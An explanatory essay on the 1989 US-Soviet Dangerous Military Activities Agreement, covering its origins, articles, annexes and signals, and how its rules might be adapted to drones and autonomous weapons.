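# The 1989 US-Soviet Dangerous Military Activities Agreement as a template for military AI rules

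## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union write rules for accidental military encounters?

The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities is a pact between the United States and the Soviet Union that deals with military accidents and does not limit weapons. The highest-ranking officers of the two armed forces signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. Under it, each side's forces follow set procedures in peacetime if they stray across the other's border, use a laser that could hurt the other's people, hinder the other's operations in a tense region, or interfere with the other's command signals.

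The officers who negotiated the 1989 agreement took for granted that each side of an encounter would have a person in control, such as a pilot who could answer a radio call or a captain who could turn the ship. Armed forces are now buying large numbers of uncrewed vehicles. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon plans to put the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027, although Congress must authorise such a command.

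Machines from rival states will meet at sea, in the air and near borders, as crews did during the Cold War, and some of those encounters will go wrong. Rules written for accidental encounters between crews might also govern those between machines. Analysts looking for a model have mostly turned to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The 1989 agreement dealt with hazards that the 1972 agreement didn't cover, so its history begins with the earlier agreement.

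### Terms

Diplomats call this kind of step a confidence-building measure, meaning a notification, communication channel or rule of conduct that lowers the risk of unwanted conflict without cutting weapons. The idea assumes that two rivals who distrust each other on nearly everything may still both want to avoid a war that neither has chosen. *Military-to-Military Arrangements for the Prevention of U.S.-Russian Conflict* (McNeill, 1994) described the US-Soviet arrangements as a way to settle operational disputes that could otherwise lead to fighting. The think tank CNAS (2021) applied the idea to military AI, proposing shared standards for information and notifications about AI-enabled systems, though it did not consider them a panacea.

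Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the classification depends on the human's role in choosing and attacking the target, not on how advanced the software is.

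An uncrewed system is any vehicle with no person aboard, whether a distant operator or its own software steers it. A drone whose pilot picks every target from a ground station is uncrewed but not an autonomous weapon, while a crewed warship can carry a gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own.

An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the human operators did not mean to attack. DefenceTalk quoted this definition from the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, along with some of the causes the Pentagon had in mind, including jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. One stated purpose of the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements rarer and less damaging. People also make such mistakes without autonomous systems, as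 in July 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter.

These definitions are American and may change. States have not agreed on a common definition, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate the competing terms. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive.

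### The 1972 agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing each other at close range. Captains cut across each other's bows, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the US destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, just after a low pass near the American carrier Essex. Neither government wanted an incident like these to start a war, but a captain with a few seconds to judge an approaching aircraft cannot easily tell intimidation from an attack.

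The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted. John Warner, then under secretary of the US Navy, and Admiral Vladimir Kasatonov led the delegations, which met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Warner, by then secretary of the navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet naval commander, at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972.

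Most of its rules take away a particular manoeuvre that the other side could misread:

- Ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvres where sea traffic is heavy.
- Ships on surveillance duty must keep a safe distance from the vessels they are watching.
- Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights at their bridges.
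- Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships manoeuvring near each other must signal with internationally accepted signals, and must warn the other side's vessels when submarines are exercising nearby.

The remaining provisions cover what happens before and after an encounter. Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the two sides meet every year to review the agreement. A captain who reports a suspected violation can therefore expect officers from the other navy to answer for it within the year.

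The agreement covers only warships on the high seas and military aircraft above them. It does not apply in territorial waters (the belt of sea along a coast that belongs to the coastal state) or to armies facing each other on land.

### What the sea rules left open

The two armies stood closest in Germany. Since 1947 each side had kept a small liaison mission in the other's occupation zone, and by the 1980s everyone understood that the missions gathered intelligence. The American mission had 14 accredited officers, who drove around East Germany unarmed in marked cars, carrying cameras and binoculars.

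On 24 March 1985, one of them, Major Arthur Nicholson, got out of a car near Ludwigslust to photograph a Soviet tank shed. *The Last American Killed During the Cold War Was an Army Major*, an article on Military.com, describes what happened next. A Soviet sergeant came out of the woods and fired. One bullet passed close to the head of Nicholson's driver, Jessie Schatz, and another hit Nicholson in the chest. The sergeant then held Schatz in the car at gunpoint, and for more than an hour nobody went to Nicholson, who bled to death. Moscow maintained that the sentry had challenged an intruder who ignored warnings, but Schatz heard no warning.

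Nicholson's commander, Colonel Roland LaJoie, drove out from Berlin and found a Soviet three-star general who wanted the car, the body and the right to interrogate Schatz. They argued in Russian for more than two hours before the general backed down. LaJoie's language training and stubbornness did a good deal to prevent further violence that evening.

Washington expelled a Soviet diplomat, and the secretary of state, George Shultz, discussed safeguards with the Soviet ambassador. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that senior officers from both militaries had met unannounced on 12 April, less than three weeks after the killing, reportedly to discuss how to prevent another. Further negotiations led to a Soviet order barring troops from using weapons or force against liaison personnel. In 1987, Soviet soldiers nevertheless fired on another American patrol and wounded a serviceman.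 The one-sided order had not been enough, though a mutual agreement would also have depended on sentries knowing about it and obeying it.

Lasers were a newer hazard. Armed forces had begun using them to measure the distance to a target or guide a missile onto it. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) explains why this equipment can injure people even when it isn't meant as a weapon. The eye focuses light at wavelengths between roughly 400 and 1,400 nanometres onto the retina, and many military rangefinders work at 1,064 nanometres. Binoculars increase the danger because they gather more light. A crew only trying to measure a distance could therefore damage the sight of a lookout on the other side, who could not know whether the beam was a measurement, a weapon or the last step before a missile launch.

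Suspicion made this worse. US intelligence had warned of Soviet interest in blinding lasers since the late 1970s, and Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, condemned the possible Soviet development of such weapons. But by Peters's account, American firms had held contracts for laser weapons of their own since the mid-1970s. In the autumn of 1987, the Pentagon complained that a Soviet ship near Hawaii had pointed a laser at US aircraft watching Soviet missile tests. The 1972 agreement forbade ships to shine lights at each other's bridges but had no such rule for aircraft cockpits.

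On 12 February 1988, the US cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron sailed into the 12-mile belt of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. Two smaller Soviet warships warned them to leave, then each steered into one of the American ships. The damage was slight and nobody fired. The United States defended the voyage as innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial waters if it does not threaten that country. The Soviet Union replied that foreign warships could use that right only along routes it had designated, and that it had designated none in the Black Sea.

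Deliberate bumping seemed to be the kind of conduct that Warner and Kasatonov had set out to end, but their 1972 agreement applied on the high seas. The United States defended the voyage as innocent passage, a right that a captain needs only in another state's territorial waters. So on either government's account of the law, the collision took place outside the area the agreement covered. It was also no accident, since the Soviet captains hit the American ships on purpose to deny a right that the Americans had entered the waters to assert.

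### The officers' negotiation

Five months later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, toured the United States as the guest of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Akhromeyev went to sea on an aircraft carrier and visited a missile silo, a field exercise and a bomber base. According to the speeches and press releases in *Selected Works of Admiral William J. Crowe, Jr., USN* (2013), the two men agreed that mistrust was one of the main obstacles between their governments and that their armed forces should do something about it. They agreed on a two-year programme of exchanges involving commanders, warships, historians, medical workers and sportsmen, and on a joint working group on "dangerous military activities".

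Major General George Lee Butler coordinated the group's work on the American side and General-Major Anatoly Bolyatko on the Soviet side. The American team drew its experts from the armed services, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. The group finished in nine months.

Crowe called it the first time that the top uniformed leaders of the two countries had dealt with such matters directly. The claim is accurate if read narrowly. Officers had taken part in earlier talks, and the day after the signing Crowe himself told Soviet officers that negotiating the 1972 agreement was among the useful things people in uniform had done during the Cold War. But a civilian had led the American delegation to those talks. CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from Stanford University's centre for international security, also reports that military officers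 headed the negotiations for the first time in 1989. It describes the result as a step towards a much wider network of talks between the two militaries. Writing in the journal Arms Control Today in 1991, the American political scientist Scott Sagan also called for a new agenda for such talks.

The officers' influence shows in the agreement's detail, which extends to the radio frequencies a pilot should try. The agreement probably also reflects the two countries' different worries. In the same speech, Crowe observed that Soviet officers, with vast land borders to defend, thought first of territorial integrity, while planners in Washington thought of access to the sea lanes. The agreement has detailed procedures for soldiers and aircrews who cross a border by mistake. An attached statement, printed with the text in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*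 (1990), says that the agreement does not affect warships' right of innocent passage.

Crowe signed the agreement in Moscow with General Mikhail Moiseyev, who had succeeded Akhromeyev as chief of the General Staff. The American government treated it as an executive agreement, which does not need Senate approval.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* reported that officials from both countries described the agreement as covering only unintentional acts. They did not aim it at cases like the 1983 shootdown, when a Soviet jet destroyed a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

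That is a tight restriction, given the incidents of the 1980s. The new border procedures would not have applied to Nicholson, because he had driven to Ludwigslust deliberately, under an arrangement that both governments accepted, and because East Germany was not Soviet national territory. They also would not have applied to the Yorktown and the Caron, which crossed the Soviet line on purpose. Of the three hazards, the agreement directly addresses only lasers, requiring each side to try to warn the other before using one that could do harm. The Black Sea dispute needed a separate instrument, a joint interpretation of the law of innocent passage that the American secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, issued in September 1989.

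## What does the 1989 agreement require, and how do its procedures work?

The treaty text published by the United Nations consists of ten short articles, two annexes and two agreed statements. The articles set out each side's obligations to the other, and the annexes contain instructions for the first minutes of an encounter, when a pilot or radar controller has to act before any diplomat hears of it.

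### Scope

The agreement applies in peacetime, when one side's forces are operating "in proximity to" the other's. It covers the Soviet Border Troops and the US Coast Guard as well as the regular forces, and it counts civilian employees as personnel. It defines equipment as ships, aircraft and ground hardware. The negotiators left out spacecraft, so harming a satellite with a laser would not count as damage to equipment.

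Article I defines nine terms, and even describes the physics of a laser, but it does not define "proximity" or "peacetime". Two ships in sight of each other are clearly in proximity, but it is less clear whether a jamming station is in proximity to an aircraft far over the horizon whose signals it disrupts.

Under Article II, each side must take "necessary measures" to prevent its own forces from doing four things:

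- entering the other side's national territory by mistake or through force majeure, meaning circumstances outside the crew's control, such as a storm or an engine failure
- using a laser whose radiation could injure the other side's people or damage their equipment
- hampering the other side's forces in a Special Caution Area, a region that both sides have designated for extra precautions, in a way that could cause injury or damage
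- interfering with the other side's command and control networks (the signals and systems through which a military directs its people and equipment) in a way that could cause injury or damage

The agreement covers accidental border crossings even when they are harmless, but it covers the other three activities only when they could injure someone or damage something. A ship may therefore measure distance with a laser too weak to injure anyone, and an aircraft may jam a radio link if nothing dangerous follows. The agreement also doesn't cover listening in on the other side's signals, because this does not hamper, interrupt or limit them.

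Article II also commits both sides to end any incident quickly and peacefully, without threatening or using force.

### How much each duty demands

Under Article IV, a force that intends to use a laser near the other side's forces, in a way that could do harm, must try to warn them first. It must also take appropriate safety measures, whether or not the warning gets through. People who believe a laser is endangering them must immediately try to contact the force using it and ask it to stop. That force must then investigate, and switch off the laser if it could in fact do harm.

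The drafters evidently expected armed forces to go on using dangerous lasers. Article IV does not stop a crew from switching on a laser after giving a warning, and the people who receive the warning are then supposed to take precautions. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), which compares incident agreements, quotes a blunter rule from some later agreements on incidents at sea that ships may not use lasers in a way that endangers a crew or damages equipment. The 1989 text relies more on the two crews talking to each other, and it leaves the crew using the laser to judge whether a complaint is justified.

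Article VI, on interference, is weaker. A force that detects dangerous interference with its command and control networks, and believes that nearby forces of the other side are causing it, "may inform" them but does not have to. The side causing the interference has no duty to warn the other beforehand. If it receives a complaint and establishes that its own activities are the cause, it must act quickly to end the interference. Article VI does not require it to investigate the complaint, although a table in Annex 1 lists investigation as the appropriate response.

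The treaty does not explain why the complaint is optional. One likely reason is that a commander who complains of jamming reveals that the jamming works. Many commanders would rather switch to a backup channel without complaining.

The rule against hampering operations takes effect only after both governments agree on a Special Caution Area. Either side may propose one, and the other may decline. Either may also ask the Joint Military Commission, the agreement's review body, to meet to discuss the proposal. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had in mind regions like the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war, where both navies were operating at close quarters.

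Inside such an area, forces must establish and maintain communications and carry out any other measures the two sides later agree on, none of which the treaty lists. Either side can end the arrangement by telling the other the date and time at which it will lapse. A government that gains from harassing the other's ships in a strait can therefore refuse to designate it, or agree and later withdraw. As written, the clause could cover a wide range of dangerous behaviour, but it depends more than any other on the goodwill of both sides at the time.

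Article III requires "great caution and prudence" near the other side's territory. Forces that stray into it must follow the procedures in the two annexes, the most detailed part of the agreement.

### Making contact

Most of these duties depend on crews being able to contact each other. Annex 1 provides for contact at three levels. Task force commanders in the same Special Caution Area can speak to each other, as can the commanders of individual ships, aircraft, ground vehicles and ground units. An aircraft's commander can also speak to the other side's air traffic controllers or radar monitors. The annex defines a commander as the individual with authority to command or lead the craft or unit.

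The agreement specifies radio frequencies, so a pilot does not need to ask headquarters how to reach the other side. Aircraft make first contact on 121.5 or 243.0 megahertz (MHz), the international emergency frequencies, then move to 130.0 or 278.0 MHz for a longer conversation. Whenever aircraft of the two sides come within sight of each other, their crews must listen on one of the emergency frequencies. Ships call each other on 156.8 MHz and ground units on 44.0 MHz, and there are shortwave frequencies for longer distances.

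The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Flight Information Handbook* (2018) gives US military aircrews fuller instructions. The procedures appear in its emergency pages, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union. An American aircraft uses the call sign "Ivory Eagle" and a Russian one uses "Sedlo". The caller repeats the other side's call sign three times, says "Delta Echo", meaning "from", and gives its own call sign once. Crews are to avoid abbreviations because the Russian operator may not fully understand English. The handbook also includes a warning that other users hold longer conversations on the same frequencies, and that the frequencies may at times be unusable.

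If radio fails or the two crews do not understand each other, ships use the International Code of Signals and the special signals developed under the 1972 agreement, while aircraft use civil aviation's standard interception signals. Annex 1 adds eight signals, each with a short English phrase split into syllables to help with pronunciation. Two of the eight share the phrase "radio contact".

| Phrase | Meaning | Visual signal from an aircraft | Expected response |
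|---|---|---|---|
| Close to territory | You are near our border | Fly alongside, rock the wings, flash the lights slowly, then make shallow S-turns | Turn away |
| Territory entered | You have crossed our border | Fly alongside, rock the wings, flash the lights rapidly, then bank gently towards the other aircraft | Follow instructions or leave |
| Request landing | I need to land | Flash the lights, rock the wings, then pitch gently up and down | Help the aircraft |
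| Radio contact | Speak to me by radio | Circle to the left around a ship; otherwise flash the lights and rock the wings | Repeat the phrase and change frequency |
| Stop interference | Something is dangerously disrupting my command network | None | Investigate and end the cause, as appropriate |
| Laser danger | My laser may create danger here | None | Take precautions |
| Stop laser | A laser is endangering me | None | Investigate and end any harmful use |

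The phrases about lasers and interference have no equivalent visual signals, so if interference also blocks the agreed frequencies, the crew has no agreed way to ask the other side to stop. It can only try to reach its own forces by whatever link still works, and those forces must then raise the matter through the official channels. That could take far longer than a close encounter between two aircraft lasts.

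Navies have their own versions of these instructions. The U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* (2021) combines guidance on the 1972 and 1989 agreements and reissues a table of supplementary signals for exchanges with Russian units.

### A border crossing, step by step

Suppose an American military transport's navigation system fails in cloud, and the crew drift towards Soviet territory without realising it. Soviet radar controllers see the aircraft coming. Under Annex 2, personnel who establish that foreign forces may cross the border by mistake must keep trying to contact them, so the controllers call on 121.5 MHz. They are supposed to warn the crew, find out what has happened, recommend a way to avoid the crossing if there is one, and offer help.

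If the American crew hear the call, they must turn away if they can. If they don't answer, a Soviet fighter pilot may fly alongside and give the signal for "close to territory", weaving about ten degrees to either side. Should the transport cross the border anyway, the pilot changes to the signal for "territory entered" and banks 15 to 20 degrees towards it, coming no closer than one wingspan. The pilot repeats this until the American crew acknowledge the signal or make radio contact. (Only the Russian and English texts of the treaty are authentic, which is just as well. In the French translation, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Accord concernant la prévention d'activités militaires dangereuses* (1989), one wing's length is the maximum distance.)

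Once over the border, the crew must "take into consideration" any Soviet instructions that suit the circumstances, then either leave or go to the place the Soviet side designates. The crew must consider the instructions but need not always obey them, so a pilot who is short of fuel could presumably refuse to fly to a distant airfield.

Annex 2 doesn't specify who chooses whether an aircraft leaves or lands. A controller who suspects spying would probably want it to land, while its crew would want to go home. The agreement provides a way for them to discuss this, but no rule for resolving a disagreement.

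If the American crew lands, the Soviet authorities must let them contact their defence attaché or consulate as soon as possible. The authorities must also look after the crew properly, protect the aircraft, help repair it and help the Americans leave at the earliest opportunity.

According to the American handbook, a crew making such a landing in Russia should expect to park in an isolated part of the airport or in a separate hangar, and may need to keep someone with the aircraft at all times. The crew members fill in a checklist in English and Russian, with questions about passengers, hazardous cargo, medical needs and repairs. They sign no documents and ask for all bills to be sent to the embassy.

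According to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the hosts also may not inspect the aircraft unless it poses a clear hazard to health or the environment. Annex 2 has no such rule. It requires only that the hosts protect the equipment, and a government that wanted to examine a reconnaissance aircraft might interpret this as allowing inspection. The American instruction may rest on a later understanding between the two militaries or on a broader legal claim about military aircraft.

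If the crew had noticed the failure themselves, they would have had to call first. Annex 2 requires personnel who know that force majeure may carry them over the border to keep trying to contact the other side. The other side must then give them instructions and as much help as it can.

Under the first agreed statement, the procedures apply even if nobody has told the other side why the aircraft came. A crew that has lost its navigation may also have lost its radio, and without this statement a government could argue that it owed nothing to an intruder who had not explained the problem.

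However, the statement doesn't help a controller tell a lost aircraft from a spy plane. Both may appear on radar as a silent aircraft heading inland, but the border procedures cover only the lost one. To be sure of keeping the agreement, a government would have to try the procedures on every unexplained military intruder, including some that turn out to have crossed on purpose.

### After an incident

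The two sides exchange information about incidents through their defence attachés. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff passes it to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the chief of the Soviet General Staff passes it to the American attaché in Moscow. Each side's most senior officer sends the information, which makes sense for an agreement that covers armies and air forces as well as navies.

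The Joint Military Commission must meet at least once a year. Its members consider whether both sides are complying, how to make their forces safer and what else might improve the agreement. According to Raynova, they review documents or evidence that either side submits about encounters. The commission cannot rule that one side was at fault or impose a penalty. The treaty doesn't provide for inspectors or an outside arbitrator, so a government that disputes the other's account of an incident can only argue its case.

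The agreement has no expiry date. Either side can end it on six months' written notice and does not have to give a reason.

### Limits

Article VIII preserves several existing rights, including the right of individual or collective self-defence. That right is in some tension with the promise in Article II to resolve incidents without force. A commander who believes that an approaching aircraft is attacking can still fire, and the treaty has no test for whether that belief is reasonable. The procedures make a mistaken belief less likely by giving both crews more chances to explain themselves.

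The agreement also does not change rights of navigation and overflight. The second agreed statement confirms this for innocent passage, the right at issue in the 1988 Black Sea collisions. Annex 2 makes the duty to leave or land subject to the rights in Article VIII, so a crew could reject an instruction on the ground that international law allowed them to be there.

The agreement has only a brief provision on allied territory. Its border procedures protect the "national territory" of the two parties, which excludes both German states. The agreement could still cover the use of a dangerous laser or harmful jamming there, in which case the party whose ally was affected has the right to consult that ally about what to do.

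The agreement does not cover civilian aircraft. Officials had said that it was not aimed at cases like the South Korean airliner of 1983, and the definitions in Article I include only military aircraft belonging to the United States or the Soviet Union. The result is a little odd. If an American military crew had strayed along the airliner's route by mistake after 1990, the agreement would have required the Soviet side to keep trying to contact them and, if they landed where directed, to help them get home, but it would have required nothing for a civilian airliner.

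## How would these rules apply to weapons with no person aboard?

The 1989 procedures work only if somebody can hear a radio call or see another aircraft rock its wings. A remote pilot may be able to do both through a drone's radio and cameras. If software is flying the aircraft, there may be nobody to contact until it returns.

### The proposals

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, set out a plan for dealing with this in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They point out that an officer in disputed waters can follow guidance as vague as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Software follows its programming even when the situation has changed and the programming no longer makes sense. It can therefore work as designed and still do something its commander would never have wanted. If the communication link fails, the commander cannot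 call the machine back, even after the two governments have agreed to stop fighting.

They propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a set of rules for how autonomous military systems behave when they meet another state's forces, especially at sea and in the air. Their models include the 1972 agreement and prize law, the old European rules on attacking and capturing ships in wartime. Captains far from home could not ask for instructions, so the rules settled in advance which ships they could attack and how they had to treat the crews.

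The agreement would have to be in writing, but it would not have to be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre suggest several measures, some for the agreement itself and some to go alongside it, and they present them as ideas to examine, not as a finished treaty:

- a "shoot-second" posture, under which autonomous systems fire only if someone has fired at them
- markings, lights or radio broadcasts that show how autonomous a system is
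- areas that autonomous systems stay out of, such as demilitarised zones or airliner routes
- advance information about deployments in disputed areas, and possibly a hotline for use during an incident

Ideally, a state that broke the rules would harm itself. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. In the First World War, prize law instead exposed submarines to attack by requiring them to surface, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

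Both men have since returned to the idea. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) included an autonomous incidents agreement among five measures governments could take short of banning all autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2026) suggested one again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Both used the 1972 agreement as the model. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Tomorrow* also recommends a version of the 1972 agreement, but for spacecraft.

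In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, proposes detailed measures for American and Chinese forces. They cover all uncrewed systems, because an observer cannot readily tell whether a person or a program is steering. Shugart recommends that the United States first issue a declaration coordinated with its allies, then seek small changes to existing accords with China, and then attempt a fuller agreement. That agreement would set working radio frequencies for uncrewed craft, ban nuclear weapons on them, and bar each side from blinding the other's navigation sensors or disrupting its control links. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time.

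CNAS tested these ideas in a tabletop exercise run by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the design. Founders Pledge, a grantmaking charity, had given CNAS $100,000 for the project. The exercise is set in 2030, when China is holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States has sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides have deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. The organisers gave each group of participants a different set of confidence-building measures that, in the scenario, had been in place before the crisis.

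Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, reported that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when leaders might want to use uncrewed systems to pressure each other. Destroying a drone is a milder step than killing a crew, so a government can use it to show resolve without making war much more likely. If that is right, a rule that protected drones from all harassment might remove a useful option. Still, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them. Shugart argued that the Americans would give up little, because they would probably program their machines that way in any case, and that a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing. Perhaps most important, American machines would not add to the confusion if Chinese ones behaved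 unpredictably, so accidents would be less likely. The participants were experts gathered in Washington who could only guess how Chinese commanders would behave.

### The Black Sea collision

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near a remotely piloted US MQ-9 Reaper drone, flew in front of it and then struck it. The drone crashed into international waters in the Black Sea. Shugart says the pilot's behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft.

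The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as "all military manned" craft other than spacecraft, so a pilot's duty to be careful near the other side's aircraft does not cover its drones. The agreement's definition of a warship also requires a crew under naval discipline.

The 1972 agreement forbids dangerous flying but does not protect drones. The 1989 agreement would cover the Reaper, because its definition of aircraft does not include the word "manned", but it does not forbid dangerous flying outside a Special Caution Area. The collision happened over international waters and involved no border crossing, and the reported manoeuvres involved neither a laser nor jamming. The clause on hampering operations would have applied only if Washington and Moscow had designated the Black Sea a Special Caution Area.

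In a CNAS report, Shugart doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to violate them. A better definition would have given Washington stronger grounds for complaint, but perhaps little else.

People decided how to respond to the loss of the Reaper, as they had in 2019, when Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone over the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre points out that an autonomous drone would follow its programming. If it were programmed to fire back, it would do so without either government having decided to escalate.

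### The 1989 clauses applied to machines

No authority has ruled on how the 1989 agreement applies to uncrewed systems, so a government's lawyers could dispute the interpretations below.

The agreement's definition of equipment seems to include uncrewed ground vehicles and most drones. It is less clear whether the agreement covers uncrewed ships, because it refers to warships and auxiliary ships without defining a warship, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines one as having a crew. According to Founders Pledge, a 2014 US-China accord refers to that definition and so seems to exclude uncrewed vessels. Loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving onto a target, might count as aircraft or as missiles. Shugart includes them because they are becoming harder to distinguish from other drones.

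The clause on accidental border crossings is a worse fit. It covers entry caused by force majeure or by "unintentional actions by such personnel". An operator who types in the wrong coordinates has acted unintentionally, and a lightning strike that disables a drone's navigation is force majeure. But if the software plots a course around a storm and crosses the border, as its program allows, nobody on the operating side has made a mistake, and the crossing isn't obviously force majeure either. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility exclude from force majeure any situation that a state's own conduct has caused, and a state chooses the software it puts in its aircraft.

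The crossing could be read as an unintentional result of the actions of the people who launched the drone, since they never meant it to cross. That reading seems sensible, but a suspicious government would not have to accept it. A new agreement could avoid the dispute by also covering equipment that behaves in a way its operators did not intend.

Another question is who answers the radio. Annex 1 provides for calls between commanders. For a remotely piloted drone, the commander is presumably the pilot at the ground station. For an autonomous one, it may be an officer supervising dozens of aircraft from another country. There is probably always a commander in the legal sense, but a call on 121.5 MHz may not reach that person. Shugart warns that uncrewed craft may not have the equipment to talk on the usual frequencies. They could at least broadcast a signal telling nearby forces how to reach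 the operator.

The laser clause needs less revision because it covers damage to equipment as well as injury to people. It applies to a laser that burns out a drone's camera. A laser that dazzles the camera for a few seconds is covered only if the dazzling could cause damage, for example by making the drone crash.

Jamming is more of a problem. The agreement's definition of a command and control network includes signals that control equipment, so it should cover the link between a drone and its operator. But a crewed aircraft that loses its radio still has a pilot. Founders Pledge expects many remotely piloted drones to switch to their own software when they lose their link, so jamming one may cut off the only person who could have stopped it.

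The 1989 agreement's interference clause applies to interference that could harm the people or equipment of the side being jammed. With an armed drone, the people most at risk may be on the side doing the jamming, a danger the drafters did not have in mind. The drone's operator is also free not to complain about the jamming, and may be too far away to use the agreed frequencies.

Shugart's rule against disrupting control links is simpler, since nobody would have to show that the jamming was dangerous. It may also be too strict for armed forces to accept. Scharre describes jamming as one of the main countermeasures against drones in Ukraine, and few commanders would promise to leave a hostile drone's link alone. A narrower rule might protect only a channel for recalling or disarming the machine. But each side would still have to tell the other which channel to leave alone, and an enemy could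 then attack it.

Special Caution Areas would need the least change. Two governments could designate a strait and agree that uncrewed systems there must carry no weapons or keep a minimum distance from crewed ships. Shugart proposes similar unarmed-only areas that either military could announce in a crisis, because neither is likely to accept permanent ones. Such areas would be most useful in disputed waters, but governments would also find them hardest to accept there. Horowitz and Scharre note that a government may fear weakening its claim to a region by keeping its forces out.

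### An autonomous aircraft at the border

Suppose an American surveillance drone, flying on its own software, loses its navigation and drifts towards Russia. Russian controllers see it on radar and call it on 121.5 MHz, as Annex 2 requires. Nobody will answer unless the drone can relay the call to a person.

The American operators may know they have lost contact with the drone but not know where it is. If they realise it may cross the border, Annex 2 arguably requires them to keep trying to reach the Russian side. But they are probably out of range of the border frequencies, and the agreement's channel through defence attachés is too slow. They would need a direct line to the Russian air defence command.

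Next, a Russian fighter flies alongside the drone, rocks its wings and makes shallow S-turns. A camera on the drone may record this, but the drone will turn away only if engineers have programmed it to recognise the signal. That may not be hard, because Annex 1 has a short, fixed list of signals, and most of them have a fixed response. They would suit a machine better than a general instruction to behave sensibly. Bad weather or a damaged camera could still prevent the drone from recognising a signal.

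If the drone crosses the border, it must either leave or land where the Russians direct. The agreement leaves that choice to the two crews, but a drone's programmers would have to make it beforehand. They would almost certainly choose to have it leave, because landing would hand the aircraft to a rival, but a drone that has lost its navigation may not be able to.

By now the Russian pilot can see that the drone has no cockpit and knows that shooting it down will kill nobody aboard. The promise to resolve incidents without force should still protect the drone. But if Moscow has decided that an entry caused by a software error is not accidental, it may conclude that the promise does not apply.

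If the drone lands, there is no crew to look after, but the duties to protect the aircraft and help it leave remain. The host government will be strongly tempted to ignore them. Iran, which had no such agreement with the United States, kept an American RQ-170 stealth drone that came down on its territory in 2011.

### A machine that fires without orders

The 1989 agreement does not include firing a weapon among its four dangerous activities. If a drone mistook a ship for a target and attacked it, the agreement would not specify what either side should do next. The duty to settle incidents peacefully might apply if jamming had led to the attack, because jamming is one of the four activities. Otherwise, the most relevant provision preserves the right of self-defence, which would allow the ship's crew to shoot back.

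An older US-Soviet agreement is more useful here. Under the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. It must also try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. A clause on unintended engagements could adapt this to autonomous weapons. It would need to:

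- apply as soon as an armed machine stops responding to its operators, without waiting for it to fire
- require the owner to report the machine's position, course and weapons at once, over a channel that both sides keep open
- require the owner to try to stop the machine, and let the other side destroy it without treating that as an attack
- commit the other side not to retaliate against anything else while the owner is cooperating, except in self-defence
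- require the owner to give a joint review body the machine's sensor records and the orders its operators sent

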